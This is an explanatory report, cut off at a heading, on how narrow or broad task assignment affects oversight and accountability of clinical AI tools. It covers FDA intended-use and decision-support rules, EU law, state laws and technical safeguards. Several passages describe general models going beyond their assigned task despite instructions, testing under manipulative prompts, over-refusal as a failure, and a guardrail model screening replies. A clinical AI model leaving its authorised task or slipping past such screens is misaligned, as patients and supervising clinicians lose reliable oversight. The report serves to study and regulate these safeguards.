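# How Narrow Task Assignment Affects Oversight and Accountability of Clinical AI Tools

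## Clinical AI tools, their tasks and the people who supervise them

Clinical AI tools are software products that use artificial intelligence in patient care. Some read scans, some calculate drug doses, and some draft doctors' letters. A narrow tool has one defined clinical task, while a multi-function system handles many, usually because it runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer open-ended requests. Both kinds make mistakes that can hurt people, so both need supervision, and somebody has to answer for the mistakes that get through. It is an open question how far a narrower task makes supervision or accountability easier.

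### A stroke alarm and a general assistant

In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted marketing of Viz.AI Contact, software that analyses CT angiograms of the brain, which are X-ray scans that show the blood vessels. When the software detects a suspected blockage in a large vessel, it sends a text notification to a neurovascular specialist, who may then get involved sooner than if a radiologist had to read the scan and report the blockage first. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the scan as usual. According to the FDA, the specialist still has to review the images on a clinical workstation and should not rely on the software alone to make or confirm a diagnosis. The FDA's letter to the company allows no diagnostic use "beyond notification".

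Testing such a product is fairly straightforward. The company ran the algorithm on 300 stored scans and compared its results with the readings of two neuroradiologists. The algorithm found 87.8% of the blockages, missing roughly one in eight, and correctly identified 89.6% of the scans without a blockage as clear, according to a database of device records from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

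OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* is a version of the company's chatbot that is free to verified clinicians in the United States. A doctor can use it to review the evidence on a treatment, to reason through a differential (the list of diagnoses that might explain a patient's symptoms), or to draft a referral, a letter to an insurer or instructions for a patient. Users can also build custom versions and connect other apps. OpenAI lists only image generation as unsupported. A set of 300 cases could not cover all these uses, and two good doctors would answer many of the requests differently.

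### Four ways to narrow a role

The stroke alarm is a slightly misleading example because it is narrow in every respect, while most tools are narrow in some respects and broad in others.

The most obvious limit on a tool's task is its output. Viz.AI Contact produces a stroke alert, whereas ChatGPT for Clinicians produces whatever text the clinician asks for. A task can also be limited to certain patients and data. Viz.AI Contact takes brain angiograms from the acute setting, so a knee X-ray lies outside its role. Users and setting are another limit. Viz.AI Contact's alerts go to neurovascular specialists in hospital networks. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT for Clinicians to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists whose licences it can verify, so even this very broad system has a fairly narrow set of users. The last limit is authority, meaning what happens as a result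 of an output, since a tool may inform, recommend or act.

In August 2026, the FDA divided authority into finer levels in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a non-binding discussion paper on AI that creates text, images or other content. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the FDA's scale in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The lowest level is information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. The second is information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third level, software takes actions under a health professional's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone. For the purposes of supervision, a tool is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician checking that case first.

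A clinical AI tool's authority can vary independently of the breadth of its task. In October 2026 Utah authorised software from the startup Nolla Health to issue first-time prescriptions for topical acne treatments on the basis of a facial scan. The state had already let another startup use AI to approve prescription refills. Nolla's software has a very narrow task and cannot prescribe any oral medicine, but its output is a prescription. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, a republished wire story whose headline overstates its contents, gives the terms of the company's agreement with the state. Two physicians must approve every prescription during the first four weeks, which cover at least 100 patients. Later stages move to review after the fact and then to monthly checks, so the software's authority grows while its task stays the same.

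ChatGPT for Clinicians, by contrast, has hardly any limit on its output and, on paper, no authority, since OpenAI describes it as support for professional judgement. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to telling someone what to do, so a chat assistant's authority may change partway through without anyone changing its settings.

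None of the four limits measures danger. Among the FDA's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep ranks as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Both are narrow and autonomous, but a wrong output does far more harm in the stroke case.

### Narrow by construction and narrow by assignment

Something has to keep a role narrow, and what that something is makes a large difference to the evidence.

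The stroke software is narrow by construction, meaning that the model can only produce outputs that belong to its task. The device record at Innolitics describes an algorithm that picks out vessels in the image, measures them and compares the measurements with fixed thresholds. It has no text input, so users can't ask it for unrelated advice, such as which blood pressure pills to prescribe. The software can still be wrong, and people can still misuse it, for instance by deciding on treatment from the compressed preview images on a phone, but it can't go outside its task on its own.

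A tool is narrow by assignment when it runs on a general model that instructions, filters, permissions or a contract restrict to one job. In ordinary use it may look identical to a tool built for only that job, but the general model still has its other abilities, so the software can go off task. The FDA's discussion paper therefore includes a proposed test of whether a device stays within its scope under manipulative prompts and over long conversations. Refusing too much would also count as a failure. Such a test would make no sense for the stroke alarm, which can do only one task, so a good record for stroke alarms is weak evidence that a general model will stay within a one-task role.

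Some products combine the two. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report glucose readings and symptoms to a conversational agent, by voice or text, and receive insulin instructions. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes a language model wrapped around a fixed dosing calculation, which runs within limits set by the patient's clinician. Steptoe, a law firm, describes it similarly. The language model cannot make up a dose under this design, but it can extract the wrong glucose reading, and the calculation will then run correctly on the wrong number. Innolitics inferred part of the design from patents, so the product may differ in detail.

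### Who checks and who answers

Oversight is the checking that people do on a tool. Before use, a regulator or a hospital examines the product and decides whether to allow it. During use, a clinician checks individual outputs. Checking every output before it takes effect is called pre-release review. After use, clinicians may review a fraction of the outputs that have already taken effect, which is called sampled review, and someone may track whether performance declines over the months. These checks can substitute for one another to some extent. The Nolla agreement replaces checks during use with checks afterwards. The FDA has asked for comment on whether it could accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for robust monitoring later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

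Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, while liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. They can fall on different people. For example, a head of radiology may have to explain a missed stroke to the family and the hospital board without owing anyone money. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* treats AI as decision support with no legal autonomy, and ties responsibility for AI-assisted decisions to the applicable law and the degree of human oversight. That would make the person who checks the AI's output a natural candidate to answer for the result, whether or not they could realistically check it.

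The developer makes the tool. The deployer, usually a hospital or clinic, puts it into clinical use, and the clinician works with its output. The regulator decides what may be sold and for what purpose. Insurers cover the others against claims, so they have reason to care how often each kind of tool fails. The patient bears the harm and generally has the least chance of spotting an error.

This set of roles fits a hospital buying a stroke alarm better than it fits clinicians using a general assistant. Clinicians sign up for ChatGPT for Clinicians individually, so the deployer may be a single doctor. (OpenAI has a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, for organisations that want central controls.) Doctors at the Mount Sinai health system likewise began using OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for medical questions, without the institution having deployed it. The Miami Herald reported that a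 third of the system's 9,000 doctors were already regular users by the time executives learned of it in a meeting with the startup's leaders.

The developer's side can also involve more than one company. Many generative products run on a foundation model, a general model that another company built and may change without warning. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever model it runs on. Responsibility after the sale is less clear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that questions remain about who must make sure performance holds up over time. She thinks vendors should do it and that "that's not always happening", while hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. OpenAI tells users that "Clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions", though a court might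 disagree.

### From single-task devices to general models

For a long time the breadth of a clinical AI tool was hardly an issue. The first AI device on the FDA's list, PAPNET, which rescreened Pap smears, dates from 1995. The list shows 42 authorisations up to the end of 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone, and the great majority of these devices do one or two things. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?*, an undated article from earlier in the shift towards broader models, called such tools "narrow specialists" and contrasted them with a coming "generalist medical AI" that would combine scans, blood tests and written records across many kinds of decision. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, March 2026) describes a split in which most approved devices still used narrow models, while research was moving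 to LLMs and to agentic AI, software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. It argues that rules written for single devices need new forms of oversight to cover such systems.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total and puts 1,230 of them in radiology.

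Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised one LLM-based device or none. Mesko counts none, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. UpDoc advertises its app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs. Both positions may be defensible, because the public record for the December clearance mentions a conversation service but identifies no foundation model, and the FDA filed the product under drug-dose calculators. When UpDoc made its announcement in June, Innolitics was unsure whether it concerned the same version of the product as the clearance. Steptoe treats the two versions as the same.

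The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. In a 2025 copy of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* page, the agency encouraged companies to include information in those summaries that would help it identify LLM-based functions. Still, an independent review supports the same conclusion. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) covered 1,016 authorisations and found no LLMs.

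Many doctors use much broader AI tools than these. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, a repost of an NBC News story, reports OpenEvidence's own figures that about 65% of US doctors used its service, across almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. In an American Medical Association survey that Optometry Times (2026) cited, 72% of physicians reported using AI in practice, up from 48% a year earlier. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies choosing functions that do not trigger device rules. Narrow tools therefore receive the closest formal scrutiny, and broad systems have mostly reached the clinic by routes other than device review.

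### The case for a small task

The argument for keeping tools narrow is that a supervisor with one task to watch has fewer kinds of output to check and can say in advance what a right answer looks like. A wrong output also has only a few possible causes. If UpDoc gives a patient the wrong insulin dose, then the patient misreported something, the conversation layer passed on a wrong fact, the calculation was wrong, or the clinician set bad limits. With decent logs, an investigator can find out which of these happened.

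A general assistant has no such short list. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the FDA's reasons for concern: open-ended inputs, several sub-tasks in one product, different outputs for similar inputs, and third-party models that outsiders can barely inspect. These features make it hard to attribute an error to the device itself. They also make the limits of the product's intended use (the purpose its maker states) uncertain, and a supervisor who cannot tell what the tool is for will struggle to recognize when it has gone beyond that purpose.

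All of this depends on a narrow tool staying on its task and on the person checking it catching its errors, and neither is safe to assume. Hospitals can put a tool to uses that nobody tested, and a general model can answer questions that its instructions forbid. People may also accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to reject it, which researchers call automation bias. This bias can affect even the use of the stroke alarm. When the software misses a blockage, it sends no alert, and the patient depends on the ordinary reading of the scan. That reading becomes less reliable if the staff who do it have come to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

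## How regulators define a tool's task

A supervisor can keep a tool within its task only if someone has defined that task. For medical devices, the manufacturer does this in a statement of intended use, and the regulator judges the device against it. In the United States, intended use also helps determine whether a product is a medical device, because federal law defines a device largely by its purpose. A product qualifies if, for example, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same code can therefore be a regulated device when one company sells it but not when another sells it for a different purpose.

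### A stroke alarm's intended use, phrase by phrase

The FDA cleared Rapid Vessel Occlusion (Rapid VO), a stroke alarm from iSchemaView, in July 2026 (FDA, 2026). It belongs to the category of triage software that began with Viz.AI's product, which the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* describes as "notification-only." Rapid VO's indications for use, the formal description of what the device is for, are a few short paragraphs long, and nearly every phrase in them rules something out.

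The input is "CTA adult head images", meaning CT angiograms, so MRI scans and children's scans are outside the task. Also excluded are scans with metal implants, excessive movement, missing slices or slices thicker than 1.5 mm. A hospital whose scanner produces 2 mm slices would be using the tool outside its limits even if no clinician had done anything unusual.

Rapid VO's task is to flag suspected large vessel occlusions in the internal carotid artery, the first two segments of the middle cerebral artery, and the basilar artery. An earlier iSchemaView product also covered smaller vessels and the vertebral arteries. When iSchemaView tested Rapid VO, it treated 43 cases with blockages outside the new limits as confounders. Rapid VO can therefore miss a blocked vertebral artery without failing at its assigned task.

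The users are "hospital networks and trained clinicians". They receive a notification with compressed preview images that, like those from Viz.AI's product, are "not intended for diagnostic use beyond notification". Anyone who receives an alert is responsible for viewing the full images, so the tool's description already partly specifies who checks it.

The indications statement lists the internal carotid and basilar arteries together but does not say how well the software performs each part of its task. In the company's test, the software found 97.6% of the 41 blockages in the internal carotid but only 84.2% of the 19 in the basilar artery, a small sample.

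The clearance letter gives these phrases legal force. If iSchemaView makes a major change to the intended use, it must submit the device to the FDA again, and failing to do so would count as adulteration and misbranding. The FDA agreed to some changes in advance. The company may retrain the algorithm on more scans or add new scanner models, provided it meets set performance limits, but it may not move to another type of imaging.

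Doctors have more freedom than the company does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved use merely because it knows that health care providers use its authorised device that way. Doctors may not know which uses are authorised, however. In a letter to providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA warned that users of stroke alarms might not know the devices were for triage only. It reminded them that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage.

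### The four criteria for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support, software that helps with decisions about patients, out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads the exemption. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body, such as an ECG trace.
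2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on it.

Rapid VO fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan. Other cases are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. The FDA accepts that medical information and patterns lie on a continuum.

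The criteria concern the data that goes into a product, the person who receives the output and the explanation that comes with it, not the number of tasks the product performs. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall for industry, an official said that a function built on an LLM may satisfy the fourth criterion if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. A broad assistant for doctors could therefore avoid device regulation, function by function, while a one-task stroke alarm cannot. This helps explain why narrow tools get most of the formal scrutiny.

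### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that corrected a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the third criterion as requiring options, so a program that names one treatment fails it. But the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

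*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially "non-device". The FDA's position is slightly different, in that the software still fails a criterion for that status but the agency is choosing not to act. The difference matters to developers because Congress created the exemption for non-device software, whereas the FDA can reverse its choice by revising the guidance again.

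Urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. A program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies for the new leniency, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Urgency also makes a device of a program that uses a radiologist's written findings, rather than the scan itself, to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer to a major centre. There is no fixed cut-off, though. At the town hall, the FDA official said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might pass, and that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device.

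The FDA worries about urgency because of automation bias. In its guidance, the agency distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). It believes time pressure makes both worse. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but it doesn't show that the FDA is wrong.

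A bigger weakness is the assumption that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. The guidance says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works. The FDA official had no specific recommendations when asked in March what kind of testing would be enough.

### Two prioritised lists

Two of the examples in the guidance are almost the same product. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient with a known cancer, and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both support decisions that are not urgent, and both compare the diagnosis and demographics in the patient's record with outcomes in a database of clinical studies. They meet the first criterion because they do not analyse images or signals, and the second because they work with medical information. They meet the third because they give a health professional a list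 of options and leave the choice to the professional.

The chemotherapy and depression programs differ on the fourth criterion. The chemotherapy program identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, shows which studies best match the patient and adds warnings from the drugs' labels, so the FDA places it outside device regulation. The depression program is a device because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the closest matches.

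The two tools have equally narrow tasks and the same authority. The developer of the depression tool could apparently change its regulatory category by adding documentation, without changing any of its recommendations. This is defensible if the documentation helps doctors catch bad rankings, but much less so if they don't read it.

### Products with several functions

Many products combine regulated and unregulated functions. A function here means a distinct purpose, so a program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. Congress told the FDA not to regulate the exempt software in a mixed product as a device, but allowed it to consider how that software affects the regulated part. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out the agency's policy. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Policy on Multi-Function* explains that the agency extended this policy beyond software to all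 products with several functions.

The manufacturer first asks whether another function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, and then whether the effect could be harmful. Shared code, memory or screens are warning signs, as is one function passing data to another. For a phone app that detects skin cancer from photographs, the FDA reviews the detection software and test results showing that it works with the pictures the phone's camera takes, but does not evaluate the camera as such.

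If the other function cannot harm the reviewed one, the FDA generally doesn't assess it. The agency acknowledges that "an approved or cleared device may include functionality that FDA has not assessed" and intends to make the extent of its review clear in its public summaries. A hospital that assumes clearance covers everything on the screen is making an understandable mistake.

The policy works best when a developer can keep functions apart. The FDA recommends separating them in the design so that the regulated function is easier to review on its own. This suits a dosing calculator with an appointment feature better than it suits an LLM, since the same model produces all of the LLM's answers and a change that improves its referral letters might also alter its advice on doses. The manufacturer is supposed to assess whether such a change could significantly affect the reviewed function. It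 may also have to report a death or serious injury when it isn't sure which function was responsible.

### Intended purpose in Europe

The EU Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer specifies in the label, instructions for use, promotional claims and clinical evaluation. Risk management starts from this purpose, an approach Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt call "forward-walking" in their 2025 article *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. The manufacturer defines the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimates and reduces the resulting risks, and then monitors the device on the market. A vague definition undermines every later step, because the manufacturer cannot estimate the risks of an undefined task.

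They argue that this order doesn't fit a general model that a developer has adapted to medicine. In their example, a tool based on an LLM helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients with suspected lung cancer. It accepts chest X-rays and medical records, and is intended for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of the disease, but not for emergency care. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray for signs of cancer, as intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model then starts distinguishing between cancer, an abscess and an infected collection of fluid around the lung. It is now assessing patients with any kind of lung disease, for whom the manufacturer never estimated the risks.

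Onitiu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a field, brings trade-offs and hazards that the intended use does not reveal. They add that some risks, such as fabricated answers, occur across all of a model's uses and need monitoring after release. High marks on medical examination questions, a common way of evaluating such models, do not establish an intended use, since treating patients is different from answering examination questions. They propose that the provider start with the users, tasks and hazards that the model's abilities make likely, and work back from those to an intended use that it can support with evidence.

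The example makes a stronger case about the risk than about the law. If the manufacturer's documents fix the intended purpose, a doctor's question about an abscess doesn't change it. The doctor has used the tool off-label (outside its intended use), as doctors have long done with drugs and other devices. Off-label use is now easier, because it takes only a differently worded question. The manufacturer still has to plan for foreseeable misuse, which could include most of medicine when the tool has an open text box. Manufacturers might not be able to predict all of it before launch, so some of the burden would fall on monitoring and on the hospitals that set the tool up.

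### When the maker disclaims diagnosis

The hardest dispute over intended use concerns chatbots for the general public. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on health records that users upload. OpenAI promotes it for uses such as understanding test results and preparing for appointments, and states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If that statement determines the intended use, the product has a good chance of staying outside device law.

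Quincy Martin, a student fellow, and Alex Peile, a law student, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that a maker's claims alone don't determine a chatbot's intended use. US law looks for objective intent, which regulators can also infer from other evidence. People will predictably ask OpenAI's chatbot about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has built no guardrails against this, Martin and Peile argue, the lack of guardrails is a feature of the design, and diagnosis is one of the product's intended uses.

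Under the Code of Federal Regulations, regulators can infer a firm's intent from a product's design, or from circumstances in which people use it, with the firm's knowledge, for a purpose the firm doesn't advertise. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists consumer intent, internal documents and "well-known uses and abuses" as possible evidence. The protection for firms that merely know about unapproved uses doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers authorised or exempt devices used by health care providers. The decision-support exemption doesn't help either, since it requires a professional user. The FDA states that software giving decision-support recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

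There is also a reasonable case that the chatbot is not a device. Under the regulation, the test is what the seller intends, and use with the seller's knowledge *may* show intent, which leaves room for other evidence, including the disclaimer. Predictable use can't be enough on its own, or search engines and home medical encyclopaedias would be devices too. The uses that OpenAI promotes are also genuine, and a person can prepare questions for an appointment without receiving a diagnosis. Martin and Peile's argument depends on guardrails being absent, but their evidence is that the advertisements don't mention any, and they don't report testing the product. Even if the chatbot is a device, the FDA can decide that enforcement isn't worthwhile.

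OpenAI's disclaimer is evidence of intent, but the chatbot's behavior when someone describes a symptom should count for more. The disclaimer is credible if the chatbot reliably declines to say what the likely cause is, but hard to believe if the chatbot uses the person's records to name a probable disease.

### Tasks reserved for people

Device law limits what a manufacturer may sell a product for. Some state laws instead reserve certain tasks for people, whatever the software's intended use. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, does this for therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics, and for supplementary support, including keeping therapy notes and finding outside resources for a client. If supplementary support involves recording or transcribing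 a session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give consent. The therapist stays fully responsible for everything the system produces.

The act forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000. These rules are in some ways easier for a supervisor to apply than an intended use, because nobody has to work out what the developer intended. They are also blunt, since the ban on therapeutic communication applies however well a system performs in trials.

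Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision.

It is uncertain how long state AI laws will last. Writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile count more than 200 such statutes across 48 states, mostly about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. They also note that a December 2025 executive order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers onerous.

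The Illinois act also has a gap, because it exempts self-help and educational materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The maker of a companion chatbot can claim this exemption by saying that the product does not offer therapy. The state then has to decide whether to believe the maker, as the FDA does when a maker says its product does not diagnose.

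## How software is kept to its task

A statement of intended use has no effect on a running program. If a stroke alarm is for adults only, something has to keep children's scans away from it, and a note in the manual may not be enough. Developers can check the inputs, limit the software to a fixed list of actions, leave the critical decision to a fixed rule, give the model instructions, have a second model screen each reply, and hand cases to a person. Most products combine some of these methods because each misses errors that another might catch.

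### Checking the inputs

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, is autonomous software built only to examine photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore®*, advertises a diagnosis within 30 seconds, with no need for a specialist to read the images afterwards. The software therefore needs a way to recognise photographs it can't judge.

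Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes the version that the FDA cleared in 2022. The operator takes two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and one on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The clinic's computer sends the photographs to a data centre, where the software assesses their quality and looks for disease. It can return only three results: more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality.

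The "insufficient quality" result keeps the software from clearing an eye when the photograph is too blurred to show damage, but it doesn't screen out patients the device isn't meant for. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, from the original 2018 application, restricts the device to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A photograph doesn't show whether a patient has already been diagnosed, so the clinic's staff have to enforce that limit. The FDA also tied both versions to a single camera, the Topcon NW400. If the clinic uses that camera, its images will be more like the ones in the tests.

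Software that checks for one eye disease can't report another, such as glaucoma, so even a good photograph of the right patient can produce a misleading result. "Not detected" would be correct for the disease the software checks for, but the patient might think her eyes are fine. The FDA's summary warns patients not to rely on the device for any other disease, but the warning only helps if somebody passes it on.

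### A closed list and a fixed rule

UpDoc, the insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, takes some of its input from conversation, which is much harder to check than a photograph. Most of its safeguards apply after the conversation, and the FDA's published summary of the December 2025 clearance describes them.

A clinician first enters the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan gives the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the blood glucose target, and what to do about symptoms. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, text or voice. A cloud-based program calculates the next dose from these data and the clinician's plan. The summary describes the instructions as "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider".

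The program can only tell the patient to take a new dose of one of 14 insulins, check her blood sugar, eat something sweet, contact her clinician or seek medical care. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot similarly relies on a closed list of drugs. A closed list blocks every action that isn't on it, but it can't prevent a wrong choice from the list, such as a wrong dose of insulin, which can be dangerous.

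The fixed rule is meant to prevent wrong dosing choices. UpDoc changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can raise the dose only once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. The same data always produce the same dose, so a tester can work out the correct dose in advance and compare it with the software's.

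If the app repeatedly records the wrong reading, the error can compound. Suppose a patient's fasting readings are around 118 mg/dL, inside a target range of 80 to 130, but the app keeps recording 180. The rule then raises the dose. Under the default cap, 20 units could become 24 at the first adjustment, about 29 at the second and about 35 at the third. At the shortest interval, the third increase would come six days after the first, unless the clinician's maximum dose prevented it.

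By then the patient might well feel shaky or confused. If she reports a symptom that the plan covers, UpDoc may change the dose, or it may lock and tell her to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, UpDoc always locks. Responding to symptoms catches some errors that the arithmetic can't, although she may report the symptom through the same conversation in which the number went wrong.

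### What the language model does in UpDoc

The FDA's public documents on UpDoc never mention a language model and describe voice and chat only as ways of entering data. The agency judged the app against d-Nav, an older insulin calculator which has patients type their readings on a keypad.

Innolitics inferred the model's role from a patent that describes giving an LLM an agenda for the conversation, a set of intents (things a patient may be trying to do) and slots (blanks to fill, such as today's glucose reading). If that inference is right, the LLM's job is to take a statement such as "I was one-eighteen this morning" and enter 118 in the correct blank.

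The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* supports the split between conversation and dosing. It lists changes the company may make without a new application, all of which must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Data from a new source, such as a phone's health app, must match manually entered values exactly. The permitted changes are still fairly broad. The company may raise the maximum dose a clinician can set, redefine the symptoms the system recognises and add adjustments for carbohydrates in meals, so the closed list can grow while the method of calculation stays the same.

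There is little evidence on the conversation itself. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It gave the FDA results from software testing and from studies in which patients and clinicians used the app, and the FDA concluded that both groups could use it without errors that endangered safety. The summary does not report how often the agent records the wrong value, which is the number a supervisor would most want. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 trial in *JAMA Network Open* in which the underlying technology helped patients reach their best insulin dose sooner than standard care. The company was founded after that trial, so its current product may differ from the technology tested.

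A dosing rule also doesn't limit what the agent says in ordinary conversation. If a patient asks about her husband's tablets, some other control has to keep the answer within bounds, and the FDA's summaries don't describe that control. It will matter more if the product takes on more tasks. The FDA has cleared UpDoc for one care-related task, but according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as a platform on which clinicians can deploy AI agents for various such tasks.

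### Instructions to a general model

The easiest way to limit a general model to a narrow task is to write instructions that it receives before the user's first message. For example, a developer can instruct the model to collect a medical history but not offer a diagnosis. Writing these instructions takes an afternoon, and they work most of the time.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter told two LLMs to stay within the kind of decision support that US law doesn't treat as a medical device. The models still produced the kind of output that would make them devices. Both models are now well out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that such instructions can fail than of how often they fail today.

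A model's built-in caution is not a dependable way to keep it to its task. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou compared how successive generations of models answered medical questions. Roughly a quarter of the answers from 2022 models carried a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1% of those from 2025 models. Disclaimers do not confine a model to a task, but a clinic that built a product on someone else's model and relied on it to warn patients could have lost that protection in an update without changing anything itself.

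The Google researchers behind AMIE, an LLM-based system that interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses, considered instructions alone too weak. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model tuned to be helpful may tell them. So the researchers added a second model to read each reply before the patient does.

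### A second model that screens each reply

The resulting system, g-AMIE (the g is for "guardrailed"), may take a patient's history but may not give "individualized medical advice". Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a tailored recommendation on treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle. A physician gives that advice later.

g-AMIE consists of three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent interviews the patient, drafts a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A guardrail agent checks every reply for advice and rewrites any that contain it, with at most three attempts per turn to avoid keeping the patient waiting. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient, both for a physician to review. g-AMIE therefore produces a diagnosis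 for every patient, and the guardrail is meant to ensure that the physician sees it first.

The researchers tested whether the guardrail agent could recognise advice by having three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students agreed 80% of the time, which shows that what counts as advice is unclear even to people with a written definition. The guardrail agent's accuracy was 95.96%, measured using labels from the two students who agreed most.

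That accuracy figure doesn't show what share of the advice the screening agent missed, which a supervisor would want to know. If 5% of turns contained advice, an agent that passed every turn would be right 95% of the time. The researchers also used the same conversations to compare prompts for the screening agent, which may have inflated the result. And because the screening agent and the dialogue agent run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes about what counts as advice.

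### The g-AMIE study

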